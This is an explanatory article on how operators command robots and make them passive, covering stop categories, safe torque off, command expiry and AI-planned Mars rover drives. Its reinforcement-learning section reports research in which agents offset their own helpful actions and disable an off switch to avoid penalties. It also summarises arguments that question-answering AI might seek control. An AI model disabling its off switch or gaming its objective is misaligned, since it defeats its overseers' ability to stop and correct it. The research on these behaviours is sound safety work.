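# Direct human command of robots and the limits of telling a machine to stay passive

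## What commanding a robot involves

A robot is a machine with sensors, motors and at least one computer that connects them. People control robots by sending commands through a joystick, a tablet, a line of code or a sentence of ordinary English. Most commands are for movement, but a smaller group are for staying passive, such as "stay where you are", "do nothing until I say so" or "receive messages but send none". These are the easiest commands to carry out on a machine with one power switch, but they are among the hardest to enforce on a robot with several computers, a network link and a controller that learned its behaviour from examples.

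The *operator* is the person who commands a robot and is responsible for the commands it receives. The *controller* is the hardware or software that turns commands and sensor readings into signals to the motors. The *command path* is everything between the operator's decision and the motor: the interface, network, controller, power supply, and drives (the electronics that feed current to each motor).

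### From the operator to the motor

One example is a six-joint robot arm on a wheeled base that a workshop has just reassembled after a repair. An on-board computer runs a learned controller. The motor drives share one data bus, a set of wires on which every attached device can receive the messages meant for the others. The operator wants joint 2 to move by five degrees, to see whether it turns freely.

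The operator enters the number on a tablet, which sends it over the network as a message. Before the robot moves, its software must check whether the sender is allowed to command it. To command Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot Spot, for example, a client program authenticates itself, synchronises its clock with the robot's and acquires a *lease*, a revocable token that carries the right to command, according to the company's *Robot Services*. Spot also has a software stop, which turns off motor power if any registered endpoint misses a regular check-in or denies permission when it checks in. A regular message like this, whose absence triggers a preset action, is called a *heartbeat*. Once these requirements are met, the client can switch on the motors and send a movement command. Boston Dynamics encourages short-lived commands that the client keeps resending, so that the robot stops if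 the client crashes.

When the message reaches the arm's controller, the controller turns "five degrees" into a path from the present angle to the new one and divides that path into small setpoints. It sends these one after another over the bus to the drive for joint 2, which converts each into current for the motor.

In ros2_control, an open-source framework for robot controllers, a loop reads the hardware's state, updates the controllers and writes new commands. The loop runs 100 times a second by default, according to ros2_control's *Controller Manager*. Franka Robotics' *Franka Control Interface Overview* describes an arm that accepts torque, position or velocity commands 1,000 times a second and returns measurements at the same rate.

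The loop runs whether or not a new command arrives. After joint 2 reaches its angle, the controller keeps working because gravity still pulls on the arm and the motors have to counter it. Cancelling a movement does not end the loop either. In ROS, a widely used family of robot software, the controller responds to a cancelled trajectory by default by holding the current position at once, as *Decelerate on cancel* explains. The hold lasts until a new trajectory starts. An optional setting brings the joints to rest gradually, since an abrupt stop at high speed can trigger faults or wear out the hardware. So an arm that looks idle may be receiving 600 setpoints a second over the bus, one per joint per cycle, while the operator sends nothing.

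### Goals, and who approves the steps

A *direct command*, such as "Move joint 2 by five degrees", specifies the motion, and the operator can check the result against the number. A *goal*, such as "Clear the table", specifies an outcome but leaves open which object goes first, how to grip it, where to put it and when the job is finished. Somebody or something has to make those choices, and the operator may want to influence them.

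Two arrangements are common. With a *human in the loop*, the machine needs a person's approval before it acts. With a *human on the loop*, the machine acts while a person watches and can intervene. If the operator leaves while a robot arm is clearing a table, the arm stops at its next request for approval under the first arrangement but keeps clearing under the second.

Usage is looser than these definitions suggest. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) reports that the US Department of Defense counts a weapon as "in the loop" if it engages only targets that a human operator has selected. Some guided missiles qualify, even though they use autonomous functions to do the rest after launch. The term alone therefore doesn't specify which of a robot's decisions a human approves.

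The idea of grading control in this way goes back to *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of how people steer underwater vehicles and manipulators from a distance. It proposed ten *levels of automation*, which *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) reproduces in condensed form. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At levels 2 to 4 it offers options, fewer at each step, until it suggests only one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the human vetoes it within a limited time. From level 7 upwards it acts first and informs the human afterwards, with less and less obligation to do so, and at level 10 it ignores the human. Level 5 corresponds to a human in the loop and level 6, roughly, to a human on the loop. The levels don't use the "loop" wording,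 which appears in later texts such as the *United States Air Force Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan 2009-2047* (2009). Air Force planners expected people to move from "in the loop" to "on the loop" as drones became faster at making decisions.

Critics have often faulted the scale, sometimes for claims its makers never made. Johnson and colleagues point out that the original scale covered only "a single elemental decisive step", but later writers applied it to whole systems. Clearing a table takes many such steps, and a robot may operate at level 5 when picking up a knife and at level 10 when choosing its path around a chair. Sheridan and Verplank also broke the work down into functions such as requesting options, selecting an action, approving it, starting it and telling the human about it. The list has no function for stopping, although at level 6 the computer is supposed to inform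 the human in time to stop it. Johnson and colleagues noticed this omission, which matters a great deal for passivity.

The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described automated workplaces where the operators keeping watch had "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do".

### Controllers that learn from demonstrations

For a long time, people could give a robot a goal only if a programmer had written out the steps. That has changed with the *vision-language-action model* (VLA), a learned controller that maps camera images and a written instruction to robot movements. The term dates from RT-2, a 2023 model. According to *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026), developers start with a vision-language model, which has already learned from the web to relate pictures to text, and train it further to produce robot actions alongside or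 instead of words.

The training material consists mostly of demonstrations. In a typical case a person steers the robot by remote control through a task while a computer records. Each recording, according to *LA4VLA* (2026), holds what the cameras saw, the sequence of actions and an instruction that states the goal. One well-known VLA, $\pi_0$, learned from about 10,000 hours of such data. In the notation of Kadam and Parsa, the model learns a policy

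$$\pi(A_t \mid I_t, \ell_t, q_t), \qquad A_t = [a_t, a_{t+1}, \dots, a_{t+H-1}],$$

where $I_t$ stands for the camera images at time $t$, $\ell_t$ for the instruction and $q_t$ for the robot's own joint readings. The output $A_t$ is a *chunk*, a block of the next $H$ actions. Training adjusts the model so as to shrink the error between the chunk it predicts and the chunk the demonstrator actually produced, as *From Pixels to Tokens* (2026) sets out.

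The instruction is one of several inputs to the model. *When Does Language Matter?* (Dong, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual set-up, in which the model receives the same sentence at every step while the images change, and reports that the sentence strongly affects the predicted action at some steps and hardly at all at others. The formulation above also has no separate output for "do nothing". Each $a_t$ is a list of numbers, for example joint velocities, and the robot stands still when those numbers are zero (or, if it takes positions, when they match its present pose). The model therefore has to predict stillness as it predicts any other movement, and experiments on VLAs are needed to find out whether it does so on request.

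A VLA also runs more slowly than the control loop that drives the joints. Kadam and Parsa list 1 to 3 predictions a second for the largest version of RT-2 and about 6 for OpenVLA, an open model. Predicting actions in chunks compensates for this, because the robot can carry out one chunk while the model computes the next. A method called real-time chunking fixes the actions due to run before the next chunk is ready, and the model generates only the actions after them. A new instruction from the operator can then affect the motors only after those fixed actions have run.

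Many VLAs run on a separate workstation or in a data centre and send commands to the robot over a network. But the reassembled arm runs its VLA on board, so unplugging the network cable would not disconnect the VLA from the drives.

Developers often put another model above the VLA. A *language-model agent* is a program that repeatedly calls a language model, gives it the latest observations and carries out the steps it writes. A robot's agent can break "clear the table" into "pick up the plate" and "put the plate in the sink", and pass these to the VLA one at a time. Kadam and Parsa describe one such system, Hi Robot, in which the upper model turns a user's open-ended requests and spoken or typed corrections into short subtasks for a controller based on $\pi_0$. The upper level can run even more slowly, as in MemER, a system with a memory for earlier camera images, where it runs about once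 a second.

With an agent in place, the VLA receives the subtask the agent produced, which may differ from what the operator wrote. If the operator types "wait" and the agent then outputs "pick up the cup", the VLA cannot recover the original request.

### Asking for passivity and enforcing it

A "passive" robot can be in any of four different states. A *de-energised* robot has no power at its motors. A robot in *hold* uses motor power to stay in place. A *listen-only* device receives messages but cannot send them. A robot that *acts only on command* is ready to move but starts nothing by itself. Each state has its own drawback. Spot, for example, drops to the floor if its motors suddenly lose power.

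An operator can try to bring about any of the four by telling the controller to comply (*instruction*) or by removing its ability to do otherwise (*enforcement*).

Suppose the operator of the reassembled arm types "stay still until I tell you to move". The sentence becomes $\ell_t$, one of the inputs to the VLA. The VLA keeps taking in images and producing chunks, the joint controller keeps turning chunks into setpoints, and the drives still have power, so the arm can still move. If it stays still, that is only because the numbers the VLA predicts amount to no movement.

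Suppose the operator instead opens a switch that cuts power to the drives. The motors will then not act on any chunk the VLA produces. (The arm may still sag under its own weight, which is one reason cutting the power is not always the right choice.) Spot has a similar measure. Boston Dynamics states that the robot cannot power on its actuators if any of its emergency stops is active. This holds whether the client is careful, buggy or a language model. An *interlock* is a mechanism of this sort, which sits outside the controller and blocks action unless a stated condition is met.

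A stop message to a hand-written joint controller is an instruction rather than enforcement, just as it is with a learned controller. Engineers have better grounds for relying on the hand-written controller, since they can read the code and test how it responds. But stopping the joint still depends on the message arriving, the program running and the cable being connected to the right motor, which is uncertain after a reassembly.

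Enforcement also varies in strength. ros2_control can clamp commands, bringing any setpoint outside the limits in the robot's description file to the limit and passing the others on unchanged. The controller then cannot exceed a limit, but it can still move the robot. The clamp also depends on how well that file is protected, because a program that can edit it can change the limits before the next start. If the controller can do this, the clamp is more like an instruction.

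The VLA's computer may not be the only device on the shared bus that can send commands to a drive. The controller for the wheeled base is also connected, and there may be a replacement module with old settings or a diagnostic laptop that a technician forgot to unplug. Typing "Stay still" to the VLA doesn't reach these other devices, but opening the power switch stops the motors regardless of which device sends the next setpoint.

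## Choosing what "passive" means for a given machine

Someone has to decide in advance which state a machine will enter when an operator orders it to be passive, because an operator who sees an arm swing towards a colleague has no time to make that decision. No state is safe for every machine. If the motors lose power, a parked wheeled base stays where it is, but a walking robot falls over and a drone drops. Holding still under power prevents the fall but leaves the motors live, which is dangerous if a technician's hand is inside a joint.

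### What each state leaves active

Of the four passive states, de-energised and hold restrict the motors, listen-only restricts messages, and acting only on command restricts what may start a movement. An operator who asks only for listen-only has therefore not limited the motors. A robot can be in more than one of these states at once. For example, the reassembled arm can have its motors off while its computer is in listen-only, or it can hold its position while it waits for a command.

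| State | What can still move | Energy that stays stored | What the machine can still influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| De-energised | Anything that gravity, a spring or a push can move | Raised loads, springs, compressed air, charged capacitors, the battery | People and devices that read its messages, if its computer still has power |
| Hold | The joints, by small corrections | The same, with the drives live | Anyone or anything that presses against it, and readers of its messages |
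| Listen-only | Everything the motors can move | No change | Its physical surroundings, and devices that react to its silence |
| Acts only on command | Nothing until a command arrives, then whatever the command allows | No change | Whatever its commands let it touch, and readers of its messages |

Cutting the power does not remove the energy already in the machine. A 10 kg part held 1.2 metres above the floor stores about 118 joules (10 × 9.81 × 1.2) until it comes down. Capacitors in the drives can stay charged for a while after someone opens the main switch. A technician who wants to reach into the arm therefore has to lower or prop up the load, vent any compressed air and wait for the capacitors to discharge.

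A hold has a different problem because the controller is still running. If somebody bumps the arm, the controller measures the error and sends current to the motors to correct it. It does the same if the error comes from a hand caught between the arm and the table, unless a force or current limit intervenes.

### Stop categories and safe torque off

Machine builders already have terms for three kinds of stop, defined in IEC 60204-1, a standard for the electrical equipment of machines. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* applies them to a robot arm. A *category 0* stop cuts power immediately. A *category 1* stop brings the robot to rest under control and then cuts power. A *category 2* stop also brings it to rest under control but keeps the drives powered.

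Stop categories 0 and 1 leave the motors without power, while category 2 leaves the robot in hold. None of them covers listen-only or acting only on command, so a robot can comply with its stop category and then accept a movement command from the wrong computer.

Category 0 and category 1 stops end in the same state but reach it differently. According to Universal Robots' *Glossary*, in a category 0 stop each joint brakes as fast as it can, and the arm may leave its programmed path. In a category 1 stop, the arm continues along the path until it stands still, which requires the controller and drives to keep working throughout the stop. The company uses category 0 when the arm exceeds a safety limit or when the safety-related part of the control system has a fault, because a controlled stop is hardest to trust then. For machines with a lot of inertia, *how machines stop in emergency situations*,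 from the trade magazine Control Design, recommends slowing down before removing power, because an immediate stop could itself hurt people or damage the machine.

Category 2 is for ordinary pauses. The sensor maker wenglor, in *Stop Category*, reserves it for changes of operating mode and rules it out for a shutdown in the event of danger. The drives stay live, so one wrong setpoint is enough to start the arm again.

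Many drives carry out a category 0 stop with a function called *safe torque off* (STO). A drive turns a motor by switching transistors on and off in a pattern that produces a rotating magnetic field. STO blocks the switching signals, so the motor produces no torque even though the drive is still connected to its supply. According to Schneider Electric's *Definitions*, a machine with STO needs no external power contactors (heavy switches in the supply line), costs less and responds faster. STO protects a technician from a motor that starts by itself, but not from electric shock, because the supply voltage is still present.

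STO also does not brake the motor. Schneider Electric says the drive coasts to a stop if no outside force works against it, and that STO is meant to prevent an unintended start-up rather than to stop a motor. ABB's *The Safe torque off function* lists STO as both an uncontrolled stop and a way to prevent unexpected start-up. Both descriptions fit a motor that is already at rest with nothing pulling on it, but on a joint that carries a load, STO removes the torque that was holding the load up.

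Manufacturers also use the labels differently. SEW-Eurodrive's *Notes on the stop categories according to EN 60204-1* equates a related drive function, safe stop 1 (SS1), with category 1, while Universal Robots describes its category 2 stops as type SS1 or SS2. Anyone choosing a stop for a robot should find out whether its motors still have power once it has stopped, rather than rely on the label.

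### Four machines

Suppose the reassembled arm is holding that 10 kg part 0.8 metres out from its shoulder joint. The motor has to supply about 78 newton-metres to hold it there (10 × 9.81 × 0.8), before counting the weight of the arm. STO cuts this torque to zero. If the joint has a spring-applied brake, which clamps when it loses current, the arm sags a little and stops. If the brake takes a tenth of a second to close, the part can fall by up to about 5 cm. Without a brake, the arm falls until it hits something. The gripper needs the same check, because one that relies on current or air pressure to stay closed will drop the part when it loses that supply, even if the joints stay still.

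So the sensible sequence for this arm is to hold, lower the part and then de-energise. If the arm has pinned a person, though, holding position can keep pressure on them, and closed brakes can keep them trapped. Rescuers then need a way to release the brakes by hand while somebody supports the load.

A legged robot must balance to stay standing, and no brake can do this for it. For Spot, Boston Dynamics recommends a safe power-off command, which sits the robot down gently before the motors lose power. The software stop has a similar setting, "settle then cut". A plain power-off command is available when speed matters more. Changing the software stop's configuration while the motors are on cuts their power abruptly, which can make the robot fall.

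Agility Robotics chose a category 1 stop for Digit, its two-legged warehouse robot. When someone presses the emergency stop, the motors keep their power until the robot can stop without falling over, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*. The newest model, Digit 5, has several passive behaviours. Tangermann (2026), in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*, reports that it watches for people and then avoids them, stops or sits down. Agility's chief technology officer said the choice depends on the kind of human presence the robot detects. These accounts come from the maker's own descriptions and a promotional video, which don't show how often the robot picks the right behaviour. A controlled stop also needs a working balance controller, and a fault in that controller may be the reason for stopping.

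A drone with rotors needs constant power to stay in place in the air. If the motors lose power at a height of 20 metres, the drone hits the ground after about two seconds at roughly 70 km/h, ignoring air resistance. A drone that acts only on command and loses its radio link will hold its hover until the battery runs out and then fall. Its designers therefore need to give it a preset action, such as landing, for when the heartbeat signal stops. Landing is a movement, which an operator who typed "stay still" may not expect, and a drone above a road or a crowd may have to fly somewhere else before it lands.

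A car is the opposite case, since it can stand on its parking brake for weeks without using any power. The danger comes from other traffic. A driver approaching at 100 km/h covers 42 metres in the 1.5 seconds it might take to notice a stationary car and start braking. Leaving the lane is usually better for the traffic behind, but it requires a gap, sensors that can find it and working steering. If the sensors have failed, stopping in the lane with the hazard lights on may be the lesser risk. The choice of passive state for a car therefore depends as much on where it is as on how it is built.

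### The planned standard for robots that balance

The engineering association IEEE (2025) points out in a report on humanoids that most robot standards assume a machine that is fixed in place or stays upright without actively balancing. A proposal for a new standard, published by the British standards body BSI, lists what the existing ones leave out. ISO 3691-4, for driverless industrial trucks, excludes balancing robots. ISO 10218, for industrial robots, does not address the risks of a robot moving around. ISO 13482, for service robots, does not address industrial sites.

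ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill this gap. It covers industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability". ISO defines these as robots that need active control to stay balanced and may become unstable without power. Because the definition is based on what happens when a robot loses power, it includes two-legged robots, four-legged robots and robots that balance on wheels.

The standard is not finished. In June 2026 ISO listed it as a committee draft whose consultation had begun (stage 30.20). Once the committee reaches consensus, the text becomes a draft international standard, which needs approval from at least 75% of the national bodies that vote, and then a final draft goes to a confirmation vote (ISO, 2026). According to Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the US trade association A3, the project was approved in May 2025, involves more than 120 experts from 17 countries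 and aims to publish around May 2028 (ZDNet Korea, February 2026, in Korean). Until the standard is published, a buyer cannot ask for a certificate of compliance with it, and its requirements can still change.

The draft's scope is also narrower than its title suggests. It excludes road vehicles and airborne robots, so it will not settle what "passive" should mean for the car or the drone. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction are controlled solely by an operator, for instance by remote control. A four-legged robot that a person steers entirely by joystick would therefore fall outside the standard, although it would hit the floor just as hard as one the standard covers.

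### Doing nothing as a baseline

The same difficulty appears in theoretical work on *reinforcement learning*, in which a program (the *agent*) uses a numerical reward to learn which actions to take. Researchers would like an agent to do its task and otherwise leave the world alone, but to state that mathematically, they have to define "leaving the world alone."

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the reward at each step:

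$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \cdot d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1}).$$

Here $r$ is the reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, and $s_{t+1}$ is the resulting state. The term $s'_{t+1}$ is the *baseline*, the state that counts as undisturbed. The function $d$ measures how far the actual state deviates from the baseline, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty for that deviation. A larger $\beta$ makes the agent more cautious, but only about deviating from the chosen baseline.

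One obvious baseline is the world as it was at the start. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a small simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a customer. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square, and touching the dish doesn't get it there any faster or slower. With the starting state as baseline, two of the three measures of deviation led the agent to take the sushi off the belt. Once the customer eats the sushi, the world cannot return to its starting state, so the agent avoids a penalty by preventing the meal. Krakovna and colleagues call this *interference*.

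Another baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing since the start. This prevents the interference, because the customer eats the sushi in the baseline too. But it creates a problem on a second belt, which carries a vase towards the end, where it will break. The agent earns 50 points for taking the vase off. The vase breaks in the baseline, so an intact vase counts as a deviation. Suppose the penalty for this is 2 points a step and 15 steps remain. An agent that leaves the vase off the belt ends with 20 points, while one that collects the reward and promptly puts the vase back keeps nearly all 50. Several versions of the penalty produced this second behaviour, which Krakovna and colleagues call *offsetting*.

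How the agent measures deviation matters as well. One of their measures, *relative reachability*, is

$$d(s; s') = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \max\big(0,\; R(s'; x_i) - R(s; x_i)\big),$$

where $s$ is the actual state, $s'$ is the baseline, $x_1$ to $x_N$ are all the possible states, and $R(u; v)$ expresses how easily the agent can get from state $u$ to state $v$. The formula averages the loss of options compared with the baseline. If $R$ falls with every extra step needed, the rescued vase incurs a penalty, because the state with a broken vase is now further away. If $R$ records only whether the agent can get there at all, the penalty vanishes, since the agent could always put the vase back. That version did not offset.

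Krakovna and colleagues' preferred remedy is a *stepwise* baseline, which compares the result of the latest action with what would have followed if the agent had done nothing at that step. The agent is penalised only once for rescuing the vase, when it earns the reward, and gains nothing by undoing the rescue. To catch delayed effects, such as a vase breaking after the agent places it on the belt, the method also simulates what happens next if the agent stays inactive. This baseline avoided both interference and offsetting in the belt experiments.

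In a further test, the agent could disable an off switch that would otherwise end the episode before the agent reached its goal. With the do-nothing baseline, the agent disabled the switch when the penalty counted only lost options, but not when it counted any change. This is probably because staying on gives the agent more options than being switched off, and a penalty that counts only losses ignores that gain. Krakovna and colleagues could not run their implementation of the stepwise baseline on this test.

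All of these results come from tiny grid worlds and an agent with a perfect model of what would happen if it did nothing. They show that a baseline can produce bad behaviour, but not how often it would do so on a real robot. The agent's "do nothing" action is also defined as having the same effect as switching the agent off for one step. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment would lead to a crash. An agent judged against that baseline would not be penalised for spilling coffee in the car. A better baseline would be "keep following the road", but that works only for driving. A walking robot would need "keep your balance" and a drone "keep hovering", so somebody again has to choose a passive state for each machine.

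The belts also show how an operator's wording can mislead. Although "leave everything as it is" sounds like "do nothing", a robot beside a moving belt could take it as a reason to grab the sushi to keep it in place.

### Machines that only report

A robot's computer may still send messages while the motors are off. The reassembled arm's computer could report "joint 4 calibrated, safe to switch on", and the operator would then turn on the power. If the report is wrong, it has helped cause whatever the arm does next, even though the computer moved nothing itself.

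In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined an extreme form of this arrangement that they call an *Oracle AI*, a system that acts in the world only by answering questions. They were concerned with machines far more intelligent than people, and they found that even this narrow role presents considerable challenges. The trouble comes from the answers, which people intend to use. An answer that nobody acts on would be safe but useless, and a system that can predict how its readers will respond can also choose among answers by their effects.

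In *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rorke (2017) go further and argue that most such systems would be motivated to gain more control over the world. This theoretical claim is about systems that pursue goals, so it gives little reason to worry about a diagnostic program that prints joint temperatures. But even a program with no motives can cause the more ordinary problem, in which a person trusts a mistaken report. One of their proposed designs limits how much information the system can transmit. A robot's builder can similarly restrict the robot's reports to measurements and a fixed list of fault codes, and can have the operator check the joint before restoring power.

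Listen-only closes this channel, but silence can have effects too. If a program registered with Spot's software stop went into listen-only, it would miss its next check-in, and Spot would turn off its motor power. Before muting a device, the operator needs to know which other machines are waiting to hear from it. (How to mute one reliably is a separate problem, and so is the design of emergency stops.)

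### A decision table

The table assumes the machine's controller still works. If the controller has failed, only measures that bypass it remain, such as brakes that close by themselves.

| Situation | State to choose | Check first |
|---|---|---|
| The machine stays put without power and carries nothing | De-energised | Springs, air pressure and capacitors |
| An arm is holding a load | Hold, lower the load, then de-energise | Brakes on the loaded joints; whether the gripper stays closed without power |
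| A robot has to balance | Sit down, then de-energise | Room to sit; anything it is carrying |
| A drone is in the air | Hover briefly, land, then de-energise | Battery charge; a clear place to land |
| A vehicle is in a traffic lane | Leave the lane if it can, then stop with the parking brake on | Sensors, steering and a gap in the traffic |
| A device should observe without affecting others | Listen-only, plus one of the motor states above | Which devices react to its silence |
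| A robot should be ready to work | Acts only on command, in a stable hold | Who can send a command; what happens if the link fails |

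## Writing and sending a command

Once a robot is waiting in a safe state, the operator has to write the command that ends the wait. The operator first decides how much of the movement to spell out. There are five levels of detail, ranging from a direct command for a single joint to a goal in plain language.

### Levels of command

| Level | Example | What the machine still has to work out |
|---|---|---|
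| Joint position | Joint 2 to 35 degrees | The steps in between and the current for the motor |
| Velocity | Base forward at 0.8 m/s | The speed of each wheel |
| Waypoint | Gripper to a point 20 cm above the table | The angle of every joint and the route |
| Script | A file of such commands, with conditions | Whatever its commands leave open, and whether each condition is true |
| Plain language | "Put the cup in the sink" | Which cup, how to grip it, the route and when the job is finished |

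A velocity command is the only command in the table with no built-in end. A joint told to move to 35 degrees stays there once it arrives, but a base told to drive at 0.8 m/s keeps driving. This suits a joystick, where a person constantly corrects the movement, but it is dangerous if the person looks away.

A waypoint specifies where the robot should end up but not the route it takes. A six-joint arm can usually reach the same point with several sets of joint angles, for example with its elbow up or down. An operator who has checked only the gripper's destination may be surprised by how the elbow moves.

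People can read a script and run it in a simulator before the robot moves. They can't check a plain-language command this way, because a learned controller works out the motion only as it runs. Even when the robot succeeds, that is weak evidence that the words mattered. *LangForce* (2026) describes a simulated test of 24 tasks in which a VLA that received no instructions succeeded 44.6% of the time, compared with 47.8% for one that received them.

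Real interfaces combine commands at different levels. According to Boston Dynamics, Spot accepts a target position or a velocity, as well as "sit", "stand" and "self-right". When told to "stand", the robot balances on its four legs by itself, though the operator can also specify body height and tilt.

With the reassembled arm, the operator should start by commanding joint positions, because a waypoint command would move several joints at once and a grinding noise could come from any of them.

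### What the message contains

A sound command message contains more than the movement. The table shows one for the arm's wheeled base.

| Field | Example | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Forward at 0.8 m/s | The robot has nothing to carry out |
| Reference frame | The robot's own body | "Forward" could mean the robot's front or the top of the map |
| Limits | No faster than 1 m/s | A mistyped 8 m/s goes through |
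| Sender | The workshop tablet, with the operator's login | The robot cannot check permission, and nobody can trace a mistake |
| Sequence number | 4127 | A late or repeated message counts as a new one |
| Expiry time | 0.5 seconds after sending | The base keeps driving if the link drops |

The *reference frame* is the set of axes from which the robot measures positions and directions. Boston Dynamics' *Understanding Spot Programming* explains that Spot's "stand" command, for instance, uses a frame whose origin is at the centre of the four feet, with one axis pointing up and another forward. If the operator means one frame and the software uses another, the robot can carry out the command correctly and still go the wrong way.

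Spot's messages include a client name, but it doesn't prove who sent them, because programmers can set it to any text. Boston Dynamics intends the name only for debugging. Permission depends on a separate login and on the lease that every movement command must carry.

The sequence number matters most when a reply goes missing. Suppose the tablet sends "turn joint 2 by five degrees", gets no reply and resends the message. If both copies arrive, the joint turns ten degrees, unless the robot recognises the repeated number and ignores the second copy. An absolute target such as "turn joint 2 to 35 degrees" avoids this, because repeating it leaves the joint at the same angle.

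### Replies

The operator needs at least four kinds of reply: accepted, rejected (with a reason), in progress and done. An "accepted" reply doesn't mean that the robot has carried out the command. When Boston Dynamics' Spot receives a "stand" command, it checks that its motors have power, that it has no fault and that no emergency stop is active, and then returns an identification number for the command. The client uses this number to request separate feedback on whether the robot is still processing the command and whether it is actually standing.

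A controller should report that a joint movement is done only when a sensor reading shows that the joint has moved as commanded. Sending the last setpoint is not enough, because the motor may have stalled or its cable may be loose.

A missing reply is harder to interpret because the robot may still have received the command. Spot's client software can stop waiting after a set time and report an error even if the reply is only late. Before sending a command again, the operator should query the robot to find out where its joints are and whether it is moving.

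### Expiry

Suppose the base is driving at 0.8 m/s and each command expires after 0.5 seconds. If the link drops just after a command arrives, the base can travel at most

$$0.8\ \text{m/s} \times 0.5\ \text{s} = 0.4\ \text{m}$$

before the command lapses and braking begins. Braking at 1 m/s² adds another 0.32 metres, so the operator should keep people at least 0.72 metres from the front of the base, plus some margin.

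Without an expiry time, the base continues until something else stops it, such as a wall, an empty battery or a person pressing the emergency stop. At 0.8 metres per second, it covers 8 metres in ten seconds. A heartbeat timeout would also stop it eventually, but the one in Boston Dynamics' tutorial for Spot's software stop is nine seconds, in which the base would travel 7.2 metres.

A shorter expiry reduces the distance but makes the robot more sensitive to a poor network. If the tablet sends a command every 0.1 seconds and each is valid for 0.5 seconds, four in a row can be lost without interrupting the drive. With an expiry of 0.15 seconds, the base would brake after losing one.

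Expiry also depends on the client's and robot's clocks matching. In a sample exchange published by Boston Dynamics, a message's arrival time on the robot's clock is 1.39 seconds earlier than its sending time on the client's clock. If a robot compared such a client's expiry time with its own uncorrected clock, the half-second command would remain valid for about 1.9 seconds, and the base would travel 1.5 metres instead of 0.4. An error in the other direction would make commands expire before they arrived. Spot's clients therefore have to synchronise their clocks with the robot's.

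Permission to move should expire by itself, but an order to stay still should last until someone authorized to do so withdraws it. If "stay still" expires after half a second and the robot then resumes its previous task, losing the connection will make it move.

### How delay changes the method

A person can steer a robot continuously only if the picture and the command travel quickly. With a round trip of 0.2 seconds, a base moving at 0.8 m/s covers 16 centimetres after something appears in front of its camera before the operator's response reaches the wheels, not counting the operator's reaction time. With a round trip of two seconds, it covers 1.6 metres. An operator can cope with a long delay by sending a short movement, waiting for the new picture and then sending another.

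On Mars, even this is too slow. *NASA tests AI route planning for Perseverance rover drives on Mars* (Buntz, 2026) reports that a signal takes roughly 4 to 24 minutes to travel one way. At 20 minutes each way, driving 246 metres in 10-metre steps would involve about 17 hours of waiting for signals. A command set to expire after half a second would lapse before it reached the rover.

Rover operators therefore send a whole sequence of commands and check it beforehand. They mark out a route with waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart, and the rover follows it without further help from Earth. Perseverance, the NASA rover that landed in 2021, has a system called AutoNav that steers around obstacles between waypoints. But AutoNav can only detect what is visible from the rover's position and cannot plan far ahead, so the operators' choice of route still matters. An earlier rover, Spirit,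 drove into soft sand in 2009 and never got out.

### The Perseverance drives of December 2025

On 8 and 10 December 2025, the Mars rover Perseverance followed routes that Anthropic's AI model Claude had drafted. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which operates the rover for NASA, ran the demonstration with Anthropic. JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) and Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* describe it.

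JPL's engineers first gave Claude data and experience from years of driving the rover. Claude studied the terrain using high-resolution pictures from a Mars orbiter and a model of the slopes, and identified bedrock, boulder fields, sand ripples and other features. It joined ten-metre segments into a continuous path, reviewed and revised its waypoints, and wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, a format JPL developed for an earlier rover mission.

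The engineers ran the commands through a *digital twin*, a virtual copy of the rover that they use to predict its position and any hazards along the way. They checked more than 500,000 variables and confirmed that the commands were compatible with the rover's flight software.

The engineers also reviewed the route themselves and made what Anthropic calls minor changes. Part of the route ran through a narrow corridor with sand ripples on either side. Ground-level pictures, which Claude had not received, showed the ripples more clearly, and the rover drivers divided the route more finely there. They then sent the plans to Mars. Perseverance drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December.

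JPL describes the route as made "without the input of human route planners". That can be true only of the first draft, since Anthropic reports that drivers changed the plan before it left Earth. The route as a whole was planned with humans in the loop, because people approved every waypoint before the rover moved, but nobody could supervise the drive as it happened. The second drive took two and a half hours. At its average speed, and with a signal time of 20 minutes, the rover would have gone about 66 metres further before an order to stop could reach it.

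Two successful drives show that the procedure can work, but not that Claude plans as safely as a human driver, because neither account compares the two on the same terrain or gives the number of corrections. The engineers expect the method to halve planning time, but this estimate comes from the company that makes the model.

A separate system on Perseverance, the On Board Planner, makes some decisions after the commands have arrived. It adjusts the rover's schedule to waste less time and energy, as Chien, Francis and Gaines (2026) describe in *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars*. The rover received it in late 2023, and it has since raised scientific productivity by more than 10%, according to Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026). Engineers could review Claude's output on Earth before sending it, but they cannot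 review the On Board Planner's decisions before the rover acts on them, so they have to decide in advance what it may change.

### When a robot should decline or query a command

A message can have every field in order and still ask for something impossible or harmful. Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can’t Do That*, list five conditions a robot should check before accepting an order:

1. *Knowledge*: does it know how to do this?
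2. *Capacity*: is it physically able to?
3. *Priority and timing*: can it do this now?
4. *Social role*: does this person have the standing to oblige it?
5. *Permissibility*: would doing it violate a norm, such as the norm against causing harm?

Their software expresses the last two conditions as a logical rule:

$$\text{obl}(\alpha, \varphi) \land \lnot\,\text{per}(\alpha, \lnot\varphi) \Rightarrow \text{goal}(\alpha, \varphi).$$

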